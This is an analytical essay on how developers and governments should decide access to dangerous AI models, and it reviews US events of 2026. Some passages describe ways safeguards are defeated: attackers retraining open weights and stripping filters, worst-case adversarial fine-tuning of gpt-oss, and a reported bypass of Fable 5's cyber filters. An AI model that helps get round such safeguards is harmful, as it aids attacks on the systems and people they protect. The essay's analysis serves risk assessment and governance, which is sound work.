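| Situation | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's model | Level |
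|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous open model already exists | 80 | 90 | 75 | L1 |
| Closed models are far ahead | 40 | 90 | 80 | L2 |
| No model is dangerous yet | 20 | 30 | 30 | L3 |

If a stronger open model already exists, publishing DeepSeek's may add little risk, so L1 is often reasonable. But if the stronger model needed $250,000 worth of processors and DeepSeek's ran on a laptop, many more people could use DeepSeek's for an attack, even though it scores lower. Concordia AI also warns that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities isn't necessarily less risky in use. It found V4 Pro less dangerous than the best open-weight models in every area it tested, which would place the model at L1, but also found its protection against deliberate misuse weak.

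The rule could permit far too much when closed models are well ahead. Publishing DeepSeek's model would raise the best open score from 40 to 80, well past the danger line, yet L2 doesn't require a documented safety margin. The red-line analysis might still stop the release, but that would depend entirely on where DeepSeek's experts set the red line.

The rule is stricter than necessary when no model is dangerous yet. A model with a score of 30 would face the most demanding conditions only because it had caught up with its rivals. This is a smaller problem, because DeepSeek should be able to document a wide safety margin. The paperwork could still delay a harmless model.

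A model's level can also change without any change in the model. If OpenAI released a stronger closed model, a DeepSeek model might move from L3 to L2 and become easier to publish, though it would be just as dangerous as before. If American companies kept their best models internal, DeepSeek could reach L3 sooner, because it compares its models with closed ones available through an API.

The comparison still helps estimate how much risk a release adds. DeepSeek could correct the comparison's main weakness by requiring a documented safety margin for any model close to a fixed danger threshold, wherever that threshold is set. It could make an exception if an equally capable model that is just as cheap and easy to run is already public.

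### Testing for the worst case

An attacker can retrain a model as well as remove its filters, so testing it without filters isn't enough. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make them as dangerous as possible (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained gpt-oss to do better on tasks related to biological threats and on hacking exercises, gave it tools such as web browsing, and compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

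Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High level in both fields. It seemed slightly more capable in biology than existing open models but did not substantially extend what was already possible with them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The method suits an irreversible decision because it estimates how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model. OpenAI also knew the model better than any outsider and had more computing power than most criminals. But the researchers had only the techniques of 2025, while attackers can retrain the same weights with techniques invented later. A developer that uses this method should therefore publish only if the retrained model is well below the danger threshold. It should also let outside experts try to make a more dangerous version before it publishes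 the weights.

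## Combining the criteria into a decision

A developer with good estimates of benefit, harm and power may still find that these criteria favour different options. Releasing a model's weights openly might help the most people and also lead to the most attacks. Philosophers, economists and regulators have proposed several rules for such conflicts, but each gives bad answers in some cases.

### A worked example

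The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a model that finds software flaws and can choose among four forms of access. Gains are measured in millions of person-years of secure essential services, where one person-year means one person has reliable water, power and health care for a year because defenders repaired flaws in time. A severe attack would take away 100 million person-years, so the loss *L* is 100.

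| Option | Gain | Chance of a severe attack | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open weights | 10 | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| B: general hosted access | 8 | 3% | 3 | 5 |
| C: vetted defenders first, then general hosted access | 7 | 1% | 1 | 6 |
| D: developer only | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The expected-value rule is to multiply each possible loss by its probability, subtract the total from the gain and choose the option with the highest net value, which here is C.

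The answer depends on *L*, which the developer can hardly know if nobody has ever seen an attack of this kind. Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption to see whether the choice changes with it. Two options tie when their net values are equal. For A and B:

10 − 0.1*L* = 8 − 0.03*L*, so *L* = 2/0.07 ≈ 28.6

In the same way, B and C tie at 50, and C and D at 1,000.

| Loss from a severe attack (*L*) | Best option |
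|---|---|
| Below about 28.6 | A |
| About 28.6 to 50 | B |
| 50 to 1,000 | C |
| Above 1,000 | D |

C is still the best option if an attack would be five times as bad as the developer thinks, but not if it would be less than half as bad. The same limits apply if the developer has misjudged all four chances of an attack by the same factor, because the chance and the loss affect the decision only through their product. An error in just one of the chances is more serious. If the chance of an attack under B were below 2% instead of 3%, B would be better than C. The developer should therefore spend its testing budget on finding out how much riskier general access is than vetted access.

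The table also leaves out the option of deleting the model, which would have a net value of zero because it brings no gain and no added risk. At *L* = 1,000, C and D both have a net value of −3, so even the best listed option does more harm than good. Deletion would beat D when *L* is above 400 and C when *L* is above 700. With deletion included, D would never be the best option, even for the extreme dangers where it had looked like the cautious choice.

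C's value depends on whether the second stage happens. If the restriction to vetted defenders never ends and C's gain falls to 4, its net value is 3, and B is better. If the probability of this is *q*, C's expected net value is 6 − 3*q*, so B is better when *q* is more than one third. A permanent restriction is a realistic worry, since OpenAI has delivered only part of the wider access to Astra's cybersecurity functions that it announced in September.

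### Estimates for a real model

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates the harm side of this comparison for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. It divides cybercrime into ten kinds of attack and, for each, multiplies the number of extra attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. For example, it assumes that criminals make 50,000 ransomware attempts on large organisations each year without AI, and would make 10% more, or 5,000, if anyone could use the model. It takes a success rate of 60% from AISI's simulated network and assumes $4 million of damage per success, so the extra attempts would cause $12 billion of damage a year.

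| Form of access | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| API for trusted users | $0.32 billion |
| Developer only | Less than $0.01 billion |

They compared their estimates of yearly damage with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk, although the law applies it to damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. They present their estimates as an illustration and chose most of the inputs themselves, including how much each form of access reduces harm. Their starting figure of $500 billion for all cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimated damage under public access exceeds $1 billion across that range, so they are confident only about that result.

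The figure for trusted users is much less certain. Anterola and colleagues calculate that vetting and monitoring would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of a public API's to keep the harm below $1 billion. The screening check in the earlier example let in 10% of malicious applicants. If harm fell in proportion, one such check would leave $6.8 billion of harm a year, and two independent checks would leave about $0.7 billion.

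These estimates leave out what defenders gain. Nearly three quarters of the public API figure comes from phishing and other common crimes, which defenders' own AI may be good at stopping. Reducing that part by 75% would still leave $30.7 billion. A developer that looked only at harm would keep every model to itself, because that option always has the lowest estimated harm. To choose, it also needs an equally careful estimate of the benefits, and nobody seems to have made one.

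### A ceiling on the chance of catastrophe

A ceiling removes any option that is too likely to cause a catastrophe, however large its benefits. A ceiling of 2% removes A and B from the example and leaves C as the better of the remaining two. When *L* is 100, this is also the choice with the highest expected value. When *L* is only 20, A has a net value of 8 and C has 6.8, so the ceiling loses 1.2 million person-years. That loss may be acceptable if the developer doesn't trust its estimate of *L*.

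Many industries already use risk ceilings. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a US aviation standard under which failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A similar rule would require a developer that chose C to keep adding cheap safeguards even though C is below the 2% ceiling.

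Standards in other industries vary too much to settle where the ceiling should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A 2% ceiling would be extremely permissive by any of these standards. Risk also adds up across developers, so if 20 of them each release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a severe attack, the chance of at least one such attack is about 33%.

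Setting a ceiling in advance is useful mainly because it stops a company from looking at its results and then deciding that this much risk is acceptable. But a ceiling also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk. If it reports 1.9% for B instead of 3%, it can sell access to everyone. Koessler and colleagues conclude that while risk estimates are so unreliable, ceilings should inform decisions but not determine them. For example, exceeding one could require the company to notify its regulator or run more tests. This is sensible when an estimate is close to the ceiling, but releasing open weights with an estimated risk of 10% should require much more than a notification.

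Some developers combine a fixed limit on risk with a comparison of benefits and risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework whose developer will stop work on a model if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's threat scenarios and the developer can't reduce the danger. For models below that limit, the developer considers both benefits and risks. Applying the limit first prevents a large commercial benefit from justifying a catastrophic risk. But the word "uniquely" leaves a gap, because the limit wouldn't cover a model if another company's model enabled the same attack.

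A developer can also change an option that exceeds the ceiling. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), risk management standards call for a new assessment after each new safeguard, and a developer should halt or recall a model whose risk remains unacceptable. If better filters reduced B's chance of an attack to 1.5% without reducing its gain, B would meet the ceiling and score 6.5 to C's 6. A developer can't fix open weights this way after publishing them.

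### Maximin and precaution

The maximin rule compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the least bad one. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* sums up the tradition behind this rule with the maxim "Live to fight another day". In the example, the worst outcome of every option is a severe attack, which causes a loss of 100. Subtracting that loss from each option's gain gives −90 for A, −92 for B, −93 for C and −98 for D. Because maximin ignores how likely each outcome is, it chooses A, open weights, even though that option is the most likely to lead to an attack.

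Adding deletion to the list changes the answer. If deletion's worst outcome is scored as zero, maximin favors it, and every benefit is lost. But criminals might later get a similar model from someone else and use it to attack hospitals that could have repaired their software with this one. In that case, deletion has a terrible worst outcome too. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* makes this objection to the precautionary principle, arguing that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing.

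The more modest versions of the precautionary principle mean only that uncertainty about a serious danger does not excuse inaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the principle's appeal to past cases in which people ignored early warnings and great damage followed.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two justifications for paying extra attention to bad outcomes. One is that when people can't assign precise probabilities, they should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Suppose B's chance of an attack is between 1% and 6%, and C's is between 0.5% and 2%. B scores higher at the favourable ends of these ranges (7 to C's 6.5), but C scores higher at the unfavourable ends (5 to B's 2). A cautious developer would choose C, and would lose only half a point if the favourable figures turned out to be right.

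The other justification gives worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. The Dutch nuclear industry does this. Koessler and colleagues report that its limit on the probability of an accident that kills 100 people is a hundred times lower than its limit for one that kills ten. An expected-value rule would make it only ten times lower.

Risk estimates can miss dangers that nobody has foreseen. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses an argument by Simon Grant and John Quiggin about choosing between a well-understood option and one that may bring surprises. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the danger of the less familiar option. This is a reason to add a margin to the estimated risk of open weights, which people may retrain or combine with other tools in unexpected ways. But some of those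 people will be defenders, who may produce good surprises, so the developer needs a reason to think the bad surprises will outweigh the good ones.

In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that maximin is generally a terrible idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. He allows exceptions, including worst cases that are very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify preventing those. The harder cases involve Knightian uncertainty, in which people know what might happen but can't assign probabilities to it. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein suggests that AI may pose such problems and calls his conclusion a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

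His "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" is meant for such dangers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses it to argue that governments may regulate AI before they have conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Critics reply that precaution gives up too many of the benefits of new technology, but *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) answers that cost-benefit analysis can itself support precaution when harm may spread quickly between connected systems. This is a strong argument for restricting a model that could help someone design a contagious virus, and a weaker one for restricting a model that helps fraudsters write to one victim at a time.

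Precaution is also easier to justify when it sacrifices little benefit. In the example, choosing C over B gives up 1 million person-years and cuts the chance of an attack by two percentage points. Choosing D over C gives up another 5 million and cuts the chance by only half a point.

### Thresholds and tragic conflict

Nussbaum's thresholds protect people whose losses might not show up in a total of everyone's gains and losses. But they don't settle a conflict in which either side could fall below a threshold, as with the village and the elephants.

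The developer faces a conflict of this kind. If it chooses B, attackers may use the model to shut down a hospital. If it chooses C, attackers with another tool may break into a small clinic that was still waiting for access. The thresholds also don't specify how to treat risk. If they rule out any chance of pushing someone below a threshold, they forbid all four options, but if they rule out only harm that is certain to happen, they forbid none.

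Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes the "obvious question" of what to do in such a conflict from the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis can help answer the obvious question, but someone who stops there may act as if the losers no longer had any claims. Nussbaum thinks facing the tragic question helps people design a society in which such conflicts are less common.

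The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent, in a country without decent social provisions, who can't both earn enough to feed the family and stay home to look after the children. Affordable childcare would help more than advice about which to choose, because it would make the choice unnecessary. Similarly, a developer that chooses C should ask why the clinic had to wait unprotected. It could offer to scan the clinic's software, or help pay to replace devices that nobody can repair. These measures would reduce the conflict, but the developer would still need another rule to choose between B and C today.

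### Ranking without a full scale

Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can compare policies without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) explains the logic by distinguishing an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which no other option beats. If two options are both better than all the rest but people can't rank them against each other, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

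In Sen's example, terrorists threaten to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to murder a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf can prevent only one of these. Even after thinking as hard as he can, he may be unable to say which is worse, or even that they are equally bad. But he can still be sure that either is better than the destruction of all of Iraq, so he can reasonably choose either.

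This method starts by removing dominated options. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. For example, a version of C that never gives the public access has the same 1% chance of leading to an attack as C, but a gain of 4 instead of 7. A panel can reject that version without deciding how many person-years would be lost in an attack. On gain and risk alone, none of the original four options dominates another, because every option with a larger gain is also riskier.

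The panel can then look for rankings that all its members share. Suppose their estimates of *L* range from 40 to 500. Every member ranks B above A and C above D, so the panel can drop A and D without agreeing on *L*. Members whose estimates are near the bottom of the range prefer B, and the others prefer C.

Sen calls a gap in a ranking "tentative" if more information or reflection could close it, and "assertive" if no amount of reasoning would. More tests could help if the panel's members disagree about how likely an attack is, but tests won't settle a disagreement about how many small benefits would make up for one disaster.

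In either case, the panel has to decide. Sen recalls the story of Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better. A panel that leaves the model with its developer (D) while it argues about B and C makes the same mistake, since all its members agree that D is worse than C. Sen thinks reason alone can't settle the choice between maximal options. But the panel has a practical reason to start with C, because it can widen access later more easily than it can undo an attack.

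A review in La Vie des idées questions whether people would agree even this far, since those who can't agree on Rawls's principles of justice may not agree about eliminating famines or epidemics either. Sen would probably reply that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft could both oppose slavery while disagreeing about what should come after it. If the panel's estimates of *L* ranged from 20 to 2,000, each of the four options could be someone's favourite, and the method would eliminate none of them. The method is good at removing clear mistakes, but it can't produce agreement among people who see the danger completely differently.

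### Who gains and who loses

A total also does not show how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose large organisations get most of the early access under C, while attackers concentrate on small clinics and water utilities. The next table divides the net values of B and C between people who depend on the large organisations and people who depend on the clinics and utilities.

| | Served by large organisations | Served by small clinics and utilities | Total |
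|---|---|---|---|
| B: general hosted access | 5 − 1 = 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 5 |
| C: vetted defenders first | 6.5 − 0.3 = 6.2 | 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 | 6 |

C has the higher total, but it leaves people who rely on small clinics and utilities worse off than if nobody had released the model. If the decision-maker counted these people's gains and losses twice because they have less protection to begin with, B would score higher, 6 to 5.8.

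Changing C would be better than arguing about the right weight. The developer could reserve part of the early access for security companies that serve small organisations. If this moved 1 million person-years of benefit from the first group to the second, the people served by small organisations would have a net gain of 0.8, and the total would still be 6.

Measuring benefits in money can make the problem worse. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used aviation companies' revenues to estimate how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death. If a decision-maker used revenue to value the benefits of a flaw-finding model, a bank's subscription would count for far more than a volunteer's work on free software, even if the volunteer protected more people.

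### Beneficiaries with uncertain moral status

Counting only people leaves out other beings that an attack could harm. For example, a long power cut could stop the ventilation in livestock barns and kill the animals inside. But the developer may not need to decide exactly how much those animals matter, because C is the best option for any *L* between 50 and 1,000. Even if counting their deaths raised *L* from 100 to 300, the choice would stay the same.

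AI systems are harder to account for because there can be so many of them. Suppose B runs copies of the model for 300 million more copy-years than C does, and that each copy-year is worth as much as a person-year of secure services if the copies have welfare at all. Then B beats C if the probability that the copies have welfare is more than 1 in 300. It is very hard to tell whether the probability is that high. We also don't know that the copies' lives would be good, and if they were bad, the same calculation would count against B.

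*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a precautionary principle that recommends minimising suffering in any AI system with a significant probability of sentience, but requires only relatively undemanding measures. The principle is still hard to apply, because researchers disagree about what counts as a marker of consciousness and whether such markers apply to AI at all, so they can't be confident about which systems are above the threshold. Undemanding precautions, such as letting a model end abusive conversations, make sense anyway. But a tiny, unknown probability of sentience, even multiplied by millions of copies, is a poor reason to give the public a more dangerous form of access.

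Uncertainty about moral status sometimes changes the decision. Suppose the institute in the earlier whale example is 60% confident that only people matter and 40% confident that whales matter too. The values below are again invented.

| Option | If only people matter | If whales matter too | Weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share live positions | 5 | −50 | −17 |
| Share positions a day late | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |

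If the institute followed the view it found more likely, it would share the live positions and ignore a 40% chance of doing something terrible. Weighting each view by the institute's confidence in it avoids this, but requires putting tourists' pleasure and whales' feeding on one scale, and much of the disagreement between the two views is about how to do that. Sharing delayed positions is easier to defend, because it is useful on one view and harmless on the other. When people can't agree on a scale, looking for an option like this is more productive than refining the weights.

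### When power is a limit and when it is a cost

A decision-maker can treat a concentration of power as a harm that larger benefits can outweigh, or as a limit that rules an option out. C gives its vetted defenders a temporary advantage over everyone else. If the decision-maker scores this harm at 0.5, C's net value falls to 5.5, which is still higher than B's. Weighing the harm is appropriate here because the advantage ends when general access begins, and until then many different organisations have the model.

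Power should be a limit when its holder could use it to prevent anyone from correcting the decision. Whoever compares net values assumes that people can change course if the estimates are wrong. People lose this ability if a company or government can ignore the courts and regulators meant to restrain it.

A limit also protects against the influence of whoever supplies the estimates. Among the original four options, D is best when *L* exceeds 1,000. A developer, which usually has most of the evidence, can justify keeping a powerful model to itself by exaggerating the danger. A rule against a single holder excludes D regardless of the developer's estimate.

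This rule doesn't have to force the developer to sell access to a model that can design a pandemic virus, which could be dangerous. The developer could instead give a public laboratory and a regulator their own access to the model and to the records of its internal use, so that it is no longer the only holder. If the laboratory and regulator can also stop a dangerous use, the remaining imbalance can count as a cost. If the developer refuses to share access and sets no end date for being the only holder, the imbalance should count as a limit, even if the company's current leaders seem trustworthy.

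### Using the rules together

The rules work better in combination, and the order matters:

1. List every option, including not using the model at all, and drop those that another option dominates.
2. Remove any option that exceeds the ceiling or gives someone power that nobody can check. If nothing is left, redesign the options before relaxing a limit.
3. Compare the remaining options by expected value, across the whole range of plausible chances and losses.
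4. Find out who would lose under the leading option, and change it or help them.
5. If people still can't rank two options, choose the one that is easier to change later.

In the example, the 2% ceiling removes A and B, and the rule against a single holder removes D. That leaves C and deletion, and C is better as long as *L* is below 700. But these steps can keep a restriction in place too long. If C's vetted stage never ended, B would have a higher net value than C, but the ceiling would still rule out B while its chance of leading to an attack was 3%. The developer should therefore say from the start what would bring that chance below 2%, such as better filters or repairs to the most widely used software, and open general access once independent tests confirm the drop.

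## Who may decide, and how decisions are challenged and revised

A developer that sets its own risk ceiling, estimates its own risks and decides when to widen access is judging its own case. A government can take over some of these decisions, but it has its own interests and usually knows less about the model. Between June and December 2026, the United States relied on company policies, a voluntary review, a compulsory directive and an agreement with six companies, sometimes all at once.

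### Companies, governments and shared decisions

| | Company | Government | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model and its users best | May know more about attackers, but needs the company's evidence about the model | Good, if each side discloses what it knows |
| Conflict of interest | Earns money from access and gains from its rivals' delays | May want the model for its own purposes or for its allies | The two sides may trade favours |
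| Accountability | Shareholders, customers and courts | Voters, legislators and courts | Each side can blame the other |
| Reach | Its own models | Companies within its territory | Whoever agrees to take part |

Companies have the clearest conflict of interest. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be sincere and still be proposing something that suits his company, since the company in front loses least when everyone slows down. Companies also control the evidence. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out Amodei's concession that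 "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

A government can require a company to supply information it left out, but it needs staff who can judge that information. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the American testing centre, CAISSI (until recently CAISI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings, while other people hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. A company that disputes a finding needs to know whether it came from the testers or from the president's staff.

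The agreement with six companies is a form of shared control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor the company chooses and pays may hesitate to report bad news, so a public body should at least approve the choice.

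Who should decide depends partly on how long the decision will last. A company can switch off a model within minutes, so it should be free to act alone in an emergency. But a restriction that lasts for months affects security workers, competitors and patients who have no say in the company. A public body has a better claim to make these longer-lasting decisions, provided that it can check the company's evidence and someone else can overrule it. Its reach is still limited. For example, no American agency can make DeepSeek adopt a stricter policy on publishing weights.

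### The order of 2 June

In late May, the White House abruptly postponed an order on AI and security that it had seemed ready to sign, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its wider release. Some people in the industry wanted 14, as BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains. President Trump signed a version with a limit of 30 days on 2 June. Its text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and its main provisions on access are these:

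- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The tests are classified.
- A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government work together to select those partners.
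- Nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or government approval for new models.

According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, not its release to the public. The government would therefore see a model before any other outsider in the programme.

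In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House said the government wanted to protect critical systems against new cyber threats without burdening the companies that had put the country ahead, and to give defensive tools to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Other access programmes often leave out these organisations, so helping them is a good reason for government involvement. The White House also said it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", which is difficult to reconcile with helping to choose who gets the strongest models first.

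Lawyers doubted that companies would feel free to decline the review. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the review voluntary in form, but notes that the order creates classified tests and a review period that the government manages. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warns that a company that declined might face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

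### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, the government used a compulsory power. Anthropic received a letter directing it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

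CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. A company that hasn't checked its users' nationality can't reliably exclude foreigners without excluding everyone else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises other developers to consider whether they need such checks. It also describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners.

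The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's filters, and said the officials had offered only spoken evidence of it. By Anthropic's account, the method amounted to asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, no developer could release anything new.

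The government has a stronger case than this account suggests. Officials who know of a bypass can't describe it publicly without helping attackers, and they may have intelligence about who is trying to use it. If the unfiltered model could help a foreign state break into power networks, even a few more days of access might be dangerous. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it later added a filter against this technique, so it evidently thought it worth stopping.

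The directive did not breach the order of 2 June. The order's clause against licensing covers only its section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. But developers learned that a voluntary review offered them little protection, since the government could still suspend a released model under a different law.

Limited releases followed on 26 June, and Fable 5 later returned to general use. In July, CNBC reported that government officials were choosing who received restricted models, which the White House denied. The order provides for officials to help select partners, so their involvement would not be surprising. The more important questions are whether a developer can refuse an official's choice and whether an applicant who is left out gets a reason, but outsiders can't answer them because nobody has published the criteria.

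### The framework that stayed secret

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary review. On 3 August, the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal what it had produced, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official said the government doesn't have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified, which explains why the White House may keep the framework private but gives no reason for doing so. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the framework was still unpublished.

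People briefed on the White House's meetings with companies told the press some of what the framework contains. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Several officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review, which makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible.

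The framework leaves out open models. This makes sense for weights that are already public, but it is a serious gap for models not yet released, because a review before release is most useful when the release can't be undone.

The secrecy also favours companies that took part in the discussions. Forlini's *Baffling* (2026) reports that only a select group would know the details, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that much of the industry, like the public, did not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that nobody would say whether foreign governments could qualify as partners. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It could still publish how it chooses partners and how someone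 can complain.

### Five tests of a legitimate decision

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A company that has just lost a product is not a neutral source of standards. The tests below therefore apply to companies as well as governments:

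1. **Public grounds:** The decision-maker states the danger and the authority for acting, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.
2. **Evidence open to reply:** Those affected, or a representative with security clearance, can see the evidence and answer it.
3. **Proportion:** No narrower measure would deal with the danger about as well.
4. **An end date:** The restriction lapses unless someone renews it with reasons.
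5. **Appeal:** Someone who did not make the decision can overturn it.

The June directive did a poor job of stating its grounds publicly. The letter invoked national security but did not identify the danger, although an official could have said "a bypass of the cybersecurity filters" without explaining how the bypass worked. Anthropic saw a demonstration, but spoken evidence is hard to answer and leaves nothing for a later reviewer to examine. Such an approach might be excusable for a few days in an emergency, if written evidence followed.

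The directive was also disproportionate, at least if Anthropic was right about the reason for it. An American criminal who knew the bypass could have kept using it, while a foreign engineer trying to repair the filters could not. The government could instead have told Anthropic to block the technique within a few days, and suspended the model only if that failed. If officials had evidence that foreign attackers in particular were using the bypass, they had even more reason to show it to Anthropic.

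Anthropic's statement mentions no end date or route of appeal. The company said it was working to restore access, which meant negotiating with the government that had imposed the restriction, and customers weren't part of those negotiations. The order of 2 June states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that officials leave off the list of partners would have to rely on some other law.

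The directive therefore fails most of the tests even if the danger was real. The public has no way to find out whether officials prevented an attack or cut off hundreds of millions of people over a few known flaws.

### Anthropic's pause and Amodei's proposals

Anthropic made a restrictive decision of its own in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several steps on 30 November that are easy to confuse:

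- Anthropic is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports.
- It has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend).
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

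Only the hold on releases concerns who may use an AI capability that already exists, but the training delay received more attention. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.

Amodei also argued that voluntary steps are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone. He proposed a federal law for the leading developers, with five parts:

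1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
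4. A much more capable model could not help to improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days.
5. The government could block models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that a qualified agency, such as CAISSI, would set the levels in the fifth part, and that Amodei's essay gives no figures for them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Amodei also thinks that companies that obey the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

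Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objected that nobody would regulate the regulator in Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that established companies would end up writing the rules. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but that isn't enough if the agency lacks money, a permanent director and independence from the White House. Le Pogam's objection is therefore a reason to fix the agency before giving it the power to block models. It is a much weaker reason to let companies decide, because nobody has aligned them either.

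Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes a related point from the opposite side. He thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers the government's judgement to that of companies weighing their own activities. His main complaint is that the plan is too mild. His group's model, whose results are very uncertain, gives these median delays to the full automation of AI research:

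| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout | About 2 weeks |
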